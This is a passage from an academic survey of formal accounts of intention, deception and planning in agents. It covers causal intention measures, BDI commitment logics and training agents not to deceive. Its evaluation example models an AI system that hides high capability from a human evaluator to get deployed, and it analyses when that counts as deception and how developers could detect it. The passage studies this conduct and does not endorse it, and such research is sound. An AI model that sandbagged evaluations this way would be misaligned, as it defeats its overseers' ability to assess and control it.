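Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure that requires neither the agent's subjective model nor its utilities. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. For a given state, let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities of eventually reaching an outcome that any policy under consideration could achieve. Let P_π be the probability under the agent's own policy. Then

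agency = P_max − P_min,

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Agency measures how much the agent could influence the outcome. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent makes the outcome as likely as possible and 0 if it makes the outcome as unlikely as possible. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), an agent that intends an outcome may still score below 1 because its training ended too early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment.

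Over a sequence of states, agency is a simple average, while the intention quotient is an average weighted by agency, so states where the agent had more influence count more. For example, suppose a driver first has P_min = 0.1, P_π = 0.7 and P_max = 0.9 for a collision, and these are 0.8, 0.82 and 0.9 a moment later. The intention quotients are 0.75 and 0.2, and the agencies are 0.8 and 0.1. The average agency is 0.45, and the weighted quotient is (0.8 · 0.75 + 0.1 · 0.2)/0.9 ≈ 0.69. The second state gets little weight because by then the driver could do little to prevent a collision.

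Cano Córdoba and colleagues apply the measure to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. They draw a conclusion only if the average agency is at least 0.5. They then take a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The car's quotient is 0.73, but its agency is only 0.18, so the collision itself shows little about what the car was trying to do.

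To get more evidence, they consider counterfactual scenarios in which the road is less slippery, the truck is gone or the pedestrian is more or less careful. Adding 20 such scenarios raises the quotient to 0.84 and agency to 0.50, just enough to conclude there is evidence of intention. They repeat the analysis for two other drivers in a separate set of runs.

| Driver's design | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
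|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The results match the drivers' designs, and the reckless driver's middling score sensibly represents someone who neither seeks nor avoids a collision. But Cano Córdoba designed the drivers to illustrate the method, and notes that a proper validation would compare its results with people's judgements. The procedure also stops as soon as the evidence meets the thresholds, so in close cases the result may depend on which scenarios come first.

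This measure handles erratic and rigid systems better than a single test for a change of policy, because a system that ignores the outcome will usually get a middling score over many states. But it does not distinguish aims from side effects. Suppose the neighbour's car burns only if Bob lights the fire. Then P_max and P_π are 1 and P_min is 0, so Bob's intention quotient for destroying the car is 1, although he doesn't care about the car. A scenario in which the car is parked elsewhere would reveal the difference, since Bob would burn the garage and leave the car alone. But the automatic methods keep only scenarios that still end in the outcome under investigation, so a human expert would have to add this one.

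The measure also depends on which policies the modeller allows. In the traffic example, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The allowed policies are another form of the reference set, and including such cars could lower P_min and so raise the reckless driver's quotient. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment and the agent's policy in a form that a computer can check. These are much easier to obtain for a simulated car than for a language model.

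Because the measure ignores beliefs, it can count an error as intentional. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs. In a 30 km/h zone, the car accelerates to 80 and so shows evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to obey the limit. He argues that the measure is still useful for holding manufacturers accountable, because other road users face the same danger either way. The developers, however, need to know the cause, since a better camera would fix this car but not one that intends to speed.

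## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and deception

Many intentions concern what another agent will think. A weak defender that holds its position wants the attacker to believe it is strong, and the bluff works only if the defender has correctly judged how the attacker will interpret this. A definition of deception therefore needs a model in which agents have beliefs about one another's beliefs.

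An ordinary causal game represents beliefs about other agents' beliefs only in a limited form, because all its agents share one correct model and so cannot disagree about which game they are playing. They can still lack information. The attacker, for example, may not know whether the defender is strong, but it knows how likely this is, what the defender wants and what the defender can see.

### A test that the two sides understand differently

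Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate the problem with a human evaluator testing an AI system. The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It knows its own capability level, and during the test it shows either high or low capability. The evaluator then decides whether to deploy it. The system's utility is 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she does not.

The evaluator is testing for honesty and already knows how capable the system is. She gains 1 by deploying a system that showed its true capability, loses 5 by deploying one that did not, and gets 0 if she deploys nothing. But the system believes she is testing for dangerous capabilities. It believes that she sees only what it shows her, and that she gains 1 by deploying a system with low capability and loses 5 by deploying one with high capability.

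If both sides knew they were playing the honesty game, one equilibrium would have the system show its true capability and the evaluator deploy it only if it does so. If both knew they were playing the capability game, one equilibrium would have the system always show low capability and the evaluator deploy it only if it shows low capability. The evaluator would learn nothing from what the system shows, so she would expect 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.4 from deploying it.

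In the actual situation, each side plays its part in a different equilibrium.

| True capability | What the system shows | What the evaluator does | System's utility | Evaluator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (90%) | low | deploys it | 1 | 1 |
| High (10%) | low | rejects it | −1 | 0 |

The system expects a utility of 1 but gets 0.8 on average, and it would have got 1 by being truthful. This pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either game. In the honesty game, the system could do better, and in the capability game, the evaluator could not follow her policy because she would not know the true capability. An analyst who used only one of the games would mispredict what one side does.

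### Games nested in one another

Foxabbott and colleagues represent beliefs about other agents' beliefs with a set of subjective games. Each subjective game S consists of an ordinary game and, for every agent i, a probability distribution P_i^S over the subjective games in the set. One of the subjective games is the objective model. The definition is deliberately circular because agents have beliefs about beliefs. The evaluation needs only two subjective games.

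| Subjective game | Game being played | What the evaluator is certain of | What the system is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_H (the objective model) | honesty game | S_H | S_A |
| S_A | capability game | S_A | S_A |

These two rows determine what each side believes at every level. In the first row, the system is certain of S_A, so the second row gives what it thinks the evaluator believes. There, the evaluator is also certain of S_A. The system therefore thinks that the evaluator agrees with it, that she thinks it agrees with her, and so on. The evaluator knows all this, but the system is unaware of her real view. A model of information pricing in *Data as Commodity* (2025) has the same one-way structure, with a chain of worlds in which players consider worlds further down the chain but never those further up.

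The distributions must meet a coherence condition:

P_i^S({S′ : P_i^S′ = P_i^S}) = 1.

An agent is certain that it has the beliefs it actually has, though it may be wrong about the game and about other agents. This is an idealisation, since people can be mistaken about what they believe.

### Why no common prior fits

Most work on games with incomplete information makes a further assumption, which Foxabbott and colleagues drop. The assumption is that all the agents started with the same probabilities, called a common prior, and now differ only because they have observed different things. Formally, there must be a distribution p over the subjective games such that, for every agent i and every subjective game S′,

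p(S′) = Σ p(S) · P_i^S(S′),

where the sum runs over all subjective games S. An agent's present beliefs, averaged over the situations it might have been in, must give back the prior.

In the evaluation, the system gives S_H probability 0 whichever subjective game is the true one. The condition for the system is therefore p(S_H) = p(S_H) · 0 + p(S_A) · 0 = 0, which is satisfied only by giving S_A probability 1. That prior rules out the agents' actual situation, because the evaluator is certain of S_H, and no observation could have made her certain of something to which she once gave probability 0. So no common prior can account for the beliefs of both sides.

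A common prior can represent uncertainty about the game, but not a confident mistake about it. Suppose that chance selects an honesty test with probability q and a capability test otherwise, and that the evaluator knows which test it is but the system knows only q. When its capability is high, the system expects a utility of 1 − 2q from showing low capability and 2q − 1 from showing high capability, so it hides its capability if q is below 0.5. With q = 0.01, it behaves like the mistaken system. But this model also implies that only one test in a hundred is an honesty test and that both sides know this. If most tests are in fact honesty tests, the model is wrong about how common they are, even though it describes the system's behaviour correctly.

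Foxabbott and colleagues point out that situations with a common prior have measure zero among all possible systems of beliefs, as the points on a line do within a plane. The common prior assumption could still often be close to the truth, because real agents do not pick their beliefs at random, and agents who learned from much the same evidence may come close to sharing a prior.

### Equilibria with irrational opponents

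The extensive form of a game is a tree in which every branching point is a move by a player or by chance. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that, once all the agents have their beliefs, their nested games are equivalent to extensive-form games with incomplete information. One can convert either kind into the other, and corresponding policies give each agent the same expected utility according to its own beliefs.

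Because of this equivalence, a theorem on the existence of equilibria also applies to nested games. A nested game has a Nash equilibrium if there are finitely many subjective games, every variable has finitely many values, and no agent forgets what it has seen or done, although agents may have to randomise. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies, given its own beliefs about the game.

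Foxabbott and colleagues argue that this kind of equilibrium is a poor guide to what agents will do. The evaluator needs a policy for both subjective games, but she is certain of S_H, so her policy for S_A doesn't affect her expected utility. That policy could be to toss a coin. The system is certain of S_A, so it would then expect her to toss a coin whatever it does, and its own behaviour to make no difference. Always showing low capability is therefore a best response, and the two policies form an equilibrium.

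But the system has no reason to expect a coin toss. It thinks the evaluator is playing the capability game, where deploying a system that always shows low capability is worth 0.4 to her and tossing a coin is worth only 0.2. The equilibrium requires each agent to act rationally in its own view, but it allows an agent to expect, without reason, that others will behave irrationally.

A stricter concept, Bayesian equilibrium, requires best responses in every situation in the set, including those that exist only in some agent's beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that one exists for the extensive-form version. They do not extend the concept to nested games because it applies at an earlier stage, before the agents have their beliefs. The requirement would exclude the coin toss, but it would still not determine what the system does, because the capability game also has an equilibrium in which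 the system always shows high capability and the evaluator deploys it only if it does. The system loses nothing by sending either signal, and neither has a fixed meaning, so either can be the one that gets it deployed.

### Repeated best response

Foxabbott and colleagues instead propose cutting off the hierarchy of beliefs at a finite depth. At the bottom, an agent treats every other agent's policy as fixed, so it faces an ordinary decision problem. Its best policy then replaces its beliefs in the model one level up, where another agent can respond to it. If an agent makes several decisions, the procedure starts with the last one and works backwards. After k rounds, a hierarchy of depth k gives a policy for every agent in the real game.

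The procedure has three rounds when applied to the evaluation. It starts from the assumption that the system believes the evaluator expects the system to be truthful.

1. In the system's view, the evaluator is playing the capability game and trusts what she sees, so her best response is to deploy it only if it shows low capability.
2. The system's best response to this policy is always to show low capability, and it expects her to deploy it every time.
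3. The real evaluator foresees this. She knows the true capability and deploys the system only if what it showed was true.

This is the behaviour in the first table, and neither game predicts it by itself. However, the result depends on the starting assumption.

| What the system thinks the evaluator expects | Her best response, in the system's view | The system's best response | How often the real evaluator deploys it |
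|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | deploy if it shows low | always show low | 90% |
| The opposite of the truth | deploy if it shows high | always show high | 10% |
| A display unrelated to capability | always deploy | anything | depends on what it shows |

A modeller therefore has to justify the bottom of the hierarchy. Foxabbott and colleagues defend truthfulness as a natural default for a naive observer. They also say their solution respects common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all agents are rational, know this of each other, know that they know it, and so on. This is true only down to the bottom level. In the example, the system believes the evaluator does not see it as an agent pursuing its own interests, since otherwise she would not expect it to admit to a high capability.

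The method also requires agents to be "open-minded". Whatever an agent may observe in a situation, it must give positive probability to some game in which that observation can occur. Otherwise, an agent could observe something its model rules out and have no beliefs from which to calculate a best response.

### Earlier models of nested belief

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard treatment of incomplete information in 1967. He gave each player a type, which covers everything the player privately knows or believes. Chance draws the types from a common prior, and each player learns only its own. Players who disagree about the game are then modeled as not knowing each other's types, as when a firm doesn't know whether a worker is lazy. Economists use this method in models of auctions, bargaining and insurance, and have long argued about whether assuming a common prior is justified.

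*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) represents nested beliefs by connecting several influence diagrams, one for each way an agent might think. In its example, two baseball managers hear experts recommend a move for each of them. Each manager assigns probability 0.7 to the other following the experts and 0.3 to the other working out a best response. The networks distinguish what an agent ought to do from what others expect it to do, which ordinary equilibria do not. They can express the same situations as Harsanyi's games, sometimes exponentially more compactly. Foxabbott and colleagues note, however, that the networks assume a common prior.

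The approach most similar to repeated best response comes from planning under uncertainty. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes an agent that has beliefs about both the physical world and how another agent thinks. In its example, two players face the same pair of doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. A player can listen for growls before opening a door, but the tiger may move whenever the other player opens one. How informative an earlier growl is therefore depends on whether the other player has since become confident enough to open a door.

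In this framework, an agent at level 0 treats others as noise in the environment, an agent at level 1 models others as level-0 agents, and so on. The amount of computation grows quickly with depth. With ten possible models of the other agent at each of three levels, the agent has to solve roughly a thousand planning problems. An agent at any finite level may also fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept these limitations because an equilibrium may not be unique and does not specify what an agent should do if others depart from it. Their agents can be wrong about one another, but in the framework of Foxabbott and colleagues, agents can also disagree about the structure of the game.

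An agent can be wrong about which parts of its environment are agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines an agent's "belief model" as a list of the variables it takes to be other agents and the utility function it ascribes to each. The agent expects everything on the list to adapt to its decision and everything else to stay the same.

### A definition of deception

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, who proposed the behavioural definition of belief, combined it with intention to define deception. As Sahbane and colleagues state the definition, a speaker S deceives a hearer T about a proposition φ if:

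1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent can deceive another through any action that influences it, so neither needs to speak. In the war game, the weak defender deceives the attacker by defending its position. The first condition holds because the defender intentionally causes the attacker to hold back, though only in the setting where the defender is weak. Always defending is worth 2.9 to the defender, while the honest policy of retreating when weak is worth 2.8. If the attacker held back from a weak defender anyway, the honest policy would be worth 3, and the defender would prefer it. The second condition holds because the attacker falsely believes in that setting that the defender is strong.

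The third condition also holds, but only because the defender acts the same whatever its type and so has no belief about its strength under the behavioural definition. The condition would also hold if the defender were strong.

James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, describes a traditional definition that is stricter than the causal one, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers object with the case of Michael, who does not know whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he seems to have deceived her, although he did not believe that it was dangerous. The causal definition also counts this as deception, since Michael did not believe what he told her.

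### Sincere mistakes

Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul so, and he stays at home. Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, so by that definition she deceived him, but many philosophers say that she only misled him. She did not deceive him under the causal definition either, because the third condition is not met. She would have told Paul about the talk if she had known of it, so she believes what she says.

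The behavioural definition of belief is less reliable when a speaker would have said the same thing whether or not he thought it was true. Suppose an innkeeper sincerely but wrongly believes that the mountain pass to his inn is open, and tells a traveller so. He needs customers and would have told her this even if he had known the pass was closed. Because his statement does not depend on whether the pass is open, the behavioural definition implies that he does not believe it is open and that he deceives the traveller. Most people would probably say that he is willing to deceive her but has not done so, because he told her what he thought was true. Defining belief with a subjective model gives this answer.

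Misunderstandings cause a different problem. In another of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. Suppose she tells Paul because she wants him to come, and he comes only because he likes C. S. Lewis. Steffi has intentionally caused his decision, he has a false belief about the topic, and she does not share it. All three conditions for deception hold, even though she was only ambiguous. The definition fails because it does not connect the intention with the false belief. A causal game has no variable for a belief, so the first condition can refer only to the hearer's decision.

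### Misleading truths

A speaker can deceive someone without saying anything false. Mahon gives the example of academics who book a hotel room as "Dr." so that the staff will take them for wealthier physicians. In another example, Pavel is going to Pinsk, and he tells Trofim so because he knows that Trofim distrusts him and will not believe it. Trofim assumes that this is a lie and concludes that Pavel is going to Minsk.

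If Pavel wants Trofim to look for him in the wrong town, all three conditions hold. The definition covers such cases because it does not mention statements or their truth. The example also depends on nested beliefs, since Pavel must know what Trofim thinks of his honesty, and the plan would have failed if Trofim had reasoned one step further.

True but misleading statements matter in practice because a program that checks for false statements will miss them. Starace and colleagues describe a character that Starace and Soule built for a text-based role-playing game. The character infers what a player wants and gives advice that appears helpful but suits a different goal. It used misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8% of its successful deceptions. The players were language models with assigned personalities, and the effect on their behaviour was modest, at 7.3 percentage points overall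 and 15.1 for those whose main motive was to explore.

### Failed lies

"Deceive" is a success verb, so someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has not deceived anybody. The second condition reflects this by requiring that the hearer actually have a false belief. Not all definitions in formal logic have required success, and *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) criticises one of them for never stating that the deception succeeded.

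The evaluation game contains a failed deception of this kind. A system with high capability shows low capability, but the evaluator knows its true capability and rejects the system. She has no false belief, so the system has not deceived her. This fits ordinary usage, but a developer who looked only for successful deception would miss a system that tries to deceive its evaluators and would succeed with less informed ones.

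The developer can detect such a system by applying the definition to its subjective model, as with the assassin who misses. In that model, always showing low capability is worth 1 and being truthful is worth 0.8. Being truthful would also be worth 1 if the evaluator deployed the system anyway when its capability was high, so the system intends her to deploy it in that setting. In the model, she does so because she falsely believes that its capability is low, and the system does not share this belief. The system therefore deceives her according to its subjective model.

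The same check would help with the innkeeper and the talk on Lewis. The definition of real deception could also require that the hearer has the false belief in the speaker's own model. The innkeeper is certain that the pass is open, so in his model the traveller is not mistaken. In Steffi's model, Paul knows which Lewis she means. The innkeeper and Steffi would then not count as deceivers, while Pavel and the weak defender still would. The drawback is that an observer would need to know the speaker's beliefs about the hearer's beliefs, whereas the original definition needs only their behaviour.

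Even with this addition, the definition is broader than many philosophers would accept. It does not require the speaker to cause the false belief, so a shopkeeper who uses a discount to sell an umbrella to a customer who wrongly expects rain may count as deceiving her about the weather. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one can deceive people by letting them keep a false belief, but others disagree. The definition also doesn't restrict how the speaker influences the hearer. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in vampires, many philosophers would deny that this is deception, because Andrew has given Ben no misleading evidence. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi exclude such cases by assuming that an agent can change another's beliefs only through what the other observes.

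### Training agents not to deceive

In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents not to deceive. One of their two games was the war game. In the other, a sender sees a number X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a number to a receiver, who bets on X. The sender normally gains if the bet is right. But with probability 0.1, it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up (or on 0 if X is 2). A sender that lies only in those cases tells the truth 90% of the time, so the receiver does best by trusting it.

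They compared two safeguards. The first removes the sender's influence on the other agent's decision during training, so the sender never learns to exploit it. The second, called shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks every setting for deception and accepts the new policy only if it finds none.

| Training method | War game | Number game |
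|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive, highest utility | deceptive, highest utility |
| Removing the sender's influence | best honest policy | not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | best honest policy | best honest policy |

Removing the sender's influence on the receiver fails in the number game because the sender can gain only through that influence. Removing it prevents honest advice as well as deception, whereas shielding prevents only the deception.

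These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Each agent made one move, the other agent's policy was fixed, and the best policies could be worked out by hand. Shielding requires checking every setting and starting from a policy known to be safe.

### A test for research ethics

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain deceptive AI systems but exempts research, so in 2026 Starace and colleagues proposed four risk levels for research on deception, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. If a system meets the definition, reviewers score the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, such as the severity and reversibility of the possible harm, and the highest score determines the level. Level 1 requires little more than ordinary documentation. From level 3, researchers must develop ways to detect the deception while they develop the deceptive system. Level 4 also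 requires outside security audits and notice to regulators.

Starace and colleagues chose the definition because reviewers can test it by changing a system's inputs, without settling whether the system has a mind, and because it covers true statements that mislead. They applied the scheme to eight published projects. They placed a program that bluffs in Liar's Poker at level 1, and a system that writes amendments to real bills in the US Congress while hiding which company benefits at level 4. They selected all eight because they judged that the definition covered them, so these cases do not test how well it separates deceptive systems from others.

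The hardest case for the entry test is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its developers wanted it to be largely honest and trained its dialogue on a truthful subset of game data. But they gave it a filter that rejected messages revealing hostile plans, so it could send friendly messages to a player it was about to attack. It played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know it was a machine. Starace and colleagues conclude that it deceived them about both its plans and its identity, and place it at level 2.

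The verdict is hard to reconcile with their account of intention, which is based on the purpose for which developers designed a system. They say that deception was not Cicero's design goal, but classify Cicero by what it caused people to accept. This nearly drops the first condition. One could instead test whether Cicero itself meets the condition, by arranging for the other player to cooperate whatever Cicero writes and checking whether it still sends friendly messages. The claim about identity also needs evidence about the players. By the behavioural definition, players falsely believed that Cicero was human only if they would have played differently had they known that it was not.

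## Planning as commitment and as an internal cause

Cicero's developers gave it a filter to conceal hostile plans, but none of the definitions so far covers having a plan. When Alice decides on Monday to water her plants on Friday, she settles the question for the time being and doesn't reconsider it every morning. She still has to fill in the details, such as borrowing a watering can and getting home before dark.

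Philosophers and logicians define a plan by its role in an agent's conduct, while researchers who study neural networks define it as an internal state that represents a later output and helps cause it.

### The role of plans in conduct

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman calls people "planning creatures" because they often settle in advance what they will do. He rejects the view that an intention for the future is just a combination of desires and beliefs. For example, Alice could want healthy plants and believe that watering them on Friday is the best way to get them, without having settled what she will do on Friday.

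On Bratman's account, plans come with requirements of rationality. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists several of them. Someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. The plan may start as a sketch, but the planner must fill it in when the time comes. She must be able to carry out all her plans together, and they must make sense given her beliefs about the world.

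Bratman argues that it is rational for people to resist reconsidering their plans, even though thinking again might reveal a better option, because they have little time to think and need to coordinate with one another. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies the same idea to artificial agents. In the paper's design, a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

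In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stresses that people mostly stick to their plans out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider. A hiker who has chosen a route does not get out her map at every junction. She may miss a short cut one day as a result, but her conduct is still reasonable if the habit serves her well overall. Bratman restricts this argument so that it does not recommend keeping to an obviously bad plan, which would resemble what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship". Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, adds a norm for the opposite case, in which people abandon a plan without reconsidering it, as when a cyclist finds that a bridge has collapsed and turns round at once.

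### Conditions for giving up a goal

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned part of Bratman's theory into a logic. They describe an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the central definition. An agent has a persistent goal that φ be true if:

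1. It has chosen that φ will be true later.
2. It believes that φ is not true now.
3. It will not give up this choice before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If Alice waters her plants by accidentally knocking over her watering can, this does not fulfill an intention to water them, because she did not believe she was about to do so.

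The computer scientist Munindar Singh found several faults in this definition. One is that it implies nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. After a lumberjack's first stroke, he believes that he has just made a stroke, so by the second condition he cannot have the persistent goal of having made one. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an expected outcome to every intended action. The lumberjack intends his second stroke to produce a deeper cut, which he does not yet have.

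Singh also objected that agents with two plans would have to know in advance how to fit all the steps together. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which also requires the agent to believe that what it is about to do will succeed. Alice has only a weak intention on Monday, so she doesn't need to know yet whether she will fetch the watering can before or after lunch.

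Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), follow Bratman more closely and do not define intention in terms of beliefs and goals. They represent each world that an agent considers possible as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. An agent that is unsure about the world considers several trees. To represent the agent's goals, they remove the branches it does not want. They then remove the branches to which it has not committed itself, and the agent intends whatever is true in all the resulting trees.

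They define three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it has the goal, and in their logic an agent cannot have a goal it believes is unachievable. For a robot that intends to buy bread, the differences are as follows.

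| Commitment | The robot learns that no shop will ever sell bread again | The robot no longer has the goal of getting bread |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | keeps the intention | keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | drops it | keeps the intention |
| Open-minded | drops it | drops it |

Another axiom of the logic is that agents eventually drop every intention, so a blindly committed agent always comes to believe that it has achieved what it intended. If no shop sells bread, the robot must eventually believe, falsely, that it has some. If the robot's beliefs are always true, it must actually get the bread. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that these results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Singh similarly objected that in Cohen and Levesque's theory, a persistent goal can come true without the agent doing anything about it. The axioms restrict which histories are possible without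 describing how a plan leads to its own fulfilment.

The two logics also treat side effects differently from the causal definitions. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain, even if the agent is certain that the pain will follow. The logic also allows an agent that does intend the pain, so the modeller has to specify which kind of agent it is. Under the causal definition of intention, whether the agent intends the pain follows from its utilities and the reference set.

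Neither logic specifies when an agent should reconsider its intentions. Rao and Georgeff leave that question for later work. In *Towards a theory of intention revision*, van der Hoek, Wooldridge and Jamroga (2007) observe that logicians had studied changes of belief with some success but had hardly studied how intentions change.

### Plans as entries in a database

Yoav Shoham's *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009) proposes studying such changes by treating an agent's beliefs and intentions as a database. A separate planner decides what to add, and the database must remain consistent.

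Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, develop this idea and introduce it with a story about Bobby, a household robot. The first version of Bobby drops every errand whenever it gets a new one, so it never finishes anything. The second version keeps its commitments but puts them off until the last moment, so a delay at a bridge makes it reach the grocery shop just after closing time. The third version has a fixed schedule. At noon somebody tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours, so it misses its shopping at two and there is no dinner.

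In their logic, an intention is an action with a time, such as "buy food at 2". An agent that intends an action must believe that the action's effects will follow, so Bobby can plan to cook with food it has not yet bought. An agent cannot intend an action if it believes that the action's preconditions will not hold, but it need not believe that they will, so Bobby can plan a dinner before it knows whether the guests are coming.

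The database is coherent if the agent considers it possible to carry out all its intended actions together. Checking each action separately isn't enough, because Bobby may be able to afford either food or cleaning equipment but not both. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues had found that an earlier version of the condition, by Thomas Icard and others, was too weak. If Bobby learns that it can't afford the food, it has to drop its intention to buy the food, then its belief that it will be able to cook, and then any plans that depend on cooking.

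A plan can be coherent without being sensible. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, but could pay for both only by robbing a bank in between. The two intentions are coherent, and the database may now imply that Bobby will rob the bank, a problem van Zee and colleagues acknowledge. Their database of commitments doesn't record how much anything is worth to the agent. A causal influence model represents this with utilities but has no record of commitments.

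### One policy for the whole errand

Ward and colleagues count the choice of a whole policy as a commitment. An errand in two steps shows how little this amounts to.

Suppose a robot can set out to buy bread, which is worth 10. The robot loses 2 for each half of the walk to the shop and nothing for walking home. Halfway there, it meets customers on their way back. On 80% of days most of them carry bread, on 10% of days some do, and on 10% hardly any do. The robot can then go on or turn back. It can also phone the shop, losing 1, and then go on only if there is bread left. The table shows what each choice is worth from that point, leaving out the 2 already lost.

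| Customers who carry bread | Chance that the shop has bread | Go on | Turn back | Phone first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 0.95 | 7.5 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Some | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Hardly any | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Suppose first that the robot has no phone. Its best policy is to set out, and to turn back only if hardly any customers carry bread. This is worth −2 + 0.8 · 7.5 + 0.1 · 2 = 4.2. If the robot ignored its policy and decided afresh halfway, it would make the same choices. This is true of any agent that keeps the same utilities, remembers what it has seen and updates its probabilities correctly, because whatever was best in advance for some situation is still best when the situation arises. The robot's policy for the second half of the walk therefore gives it no advantage over deciding afresh.

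A policy also differs from an ordinary plan in that it is complete. If the robot could make ten yes-or-no observations on its way, its policy would have to specify a choice for each of the 1,024 combinations. Alice's plan for Friday, by contrast, covers hardly any of the things that might happen before then. Because a policy already contains a response to every possible observation, revision, the main subject of the database approach, arises only if something happens that the model did not include.

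### What several decisions would add

Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work. Such a model could represent the choice of whether to reconsider. If the robot has a phone, using it is worthwhile only when the chance of bread is between 0.125 and 0.5, so on most days the robot should keep walking without checking. It has a special reason to check when it sees that only some customers carry bread, an observation that takes no extra effort. This resembles the habits Bratman describes.

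But phoning the shop provides new information, whereas people who reconsider often just think again about what they already know. An optimal agent in a causal influence model would learn nothing by thinking again, because it already has the best policy. Rao and Georgeff mention that deliberation could be treated as an action the agent can choose. In a causal model, the result of a calculation would then have to be a variable that the agent can observe only after spending time or other resources on the calculation. The modeller would also have to give up the assumption that the agent chooses the best of all policies.

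Preferences may also change on the way. Suppose Alice runs the same errand, without a phone, and passes a café halfway. At home, coffee is worth nothing to her, but at the café door it is worth 9, which is more than she can expect from going on. If she chooses one policy at home, she walks past the café and the errand is worth 4.2. If she decides separately at home and at the café, she always stops for coffee. The errand is then worth −2 by her preferences at home, so she stays home if she foresees this.

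People often walk past the café because they have already decided to go to the shop, but neither model represents this. To do so, a model needs a variable for the adopted plan, with an arrow from Alice's first decision to the plan and another from the plan to her second decision. Intervening on the plan could then show whether it matters. If Alice would have stopped for coffee had she planned only a walk, with the same beliefs and preferences at the café door, then her plan was a cause of her walking past. By contrast, erasing the robot's memory of its policy halfway would not change what it does if it then worked out the same choice again.

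With such a variable, adopting a plan is an action that an agent can take for a reason. If Alice would water her plants on Friday whether or not she decided to on Monday, then by the causal definition she would not decide on Monday in order to get them watered. Planning ahead would usually be pointless for an agent with unlimited time to think, stable preferences and nobody relying on it. This agrees with Bratman's view that people need plans because their resources are limited and they have to coordinate. Modelling coordination would require a causal game in which other agents can observe the plan. For example, Bobby's guests come at seven because Bobby has committed to cooking by then.

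The model would still need to allow incomplete plans. The plan variable could stand for a set of policies, which the agent narrows down over time. On Monday, Alice's set would contain every policy in which she waters the plants on Friday, whether she borrows a watering can or buys one. The definition of intention would also have to specify which decision it applies to, because the reasons for starting a plan may differ from the reasons for continuing it.

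### A later word as an internal cause

Researchers look for something like this plan variable inside neural networks. Language models produce one token at a time, so they might improvise. Suppose a model has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It could write most of the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. The earlier words would then be means to an end, like a robot's instrumental goals.

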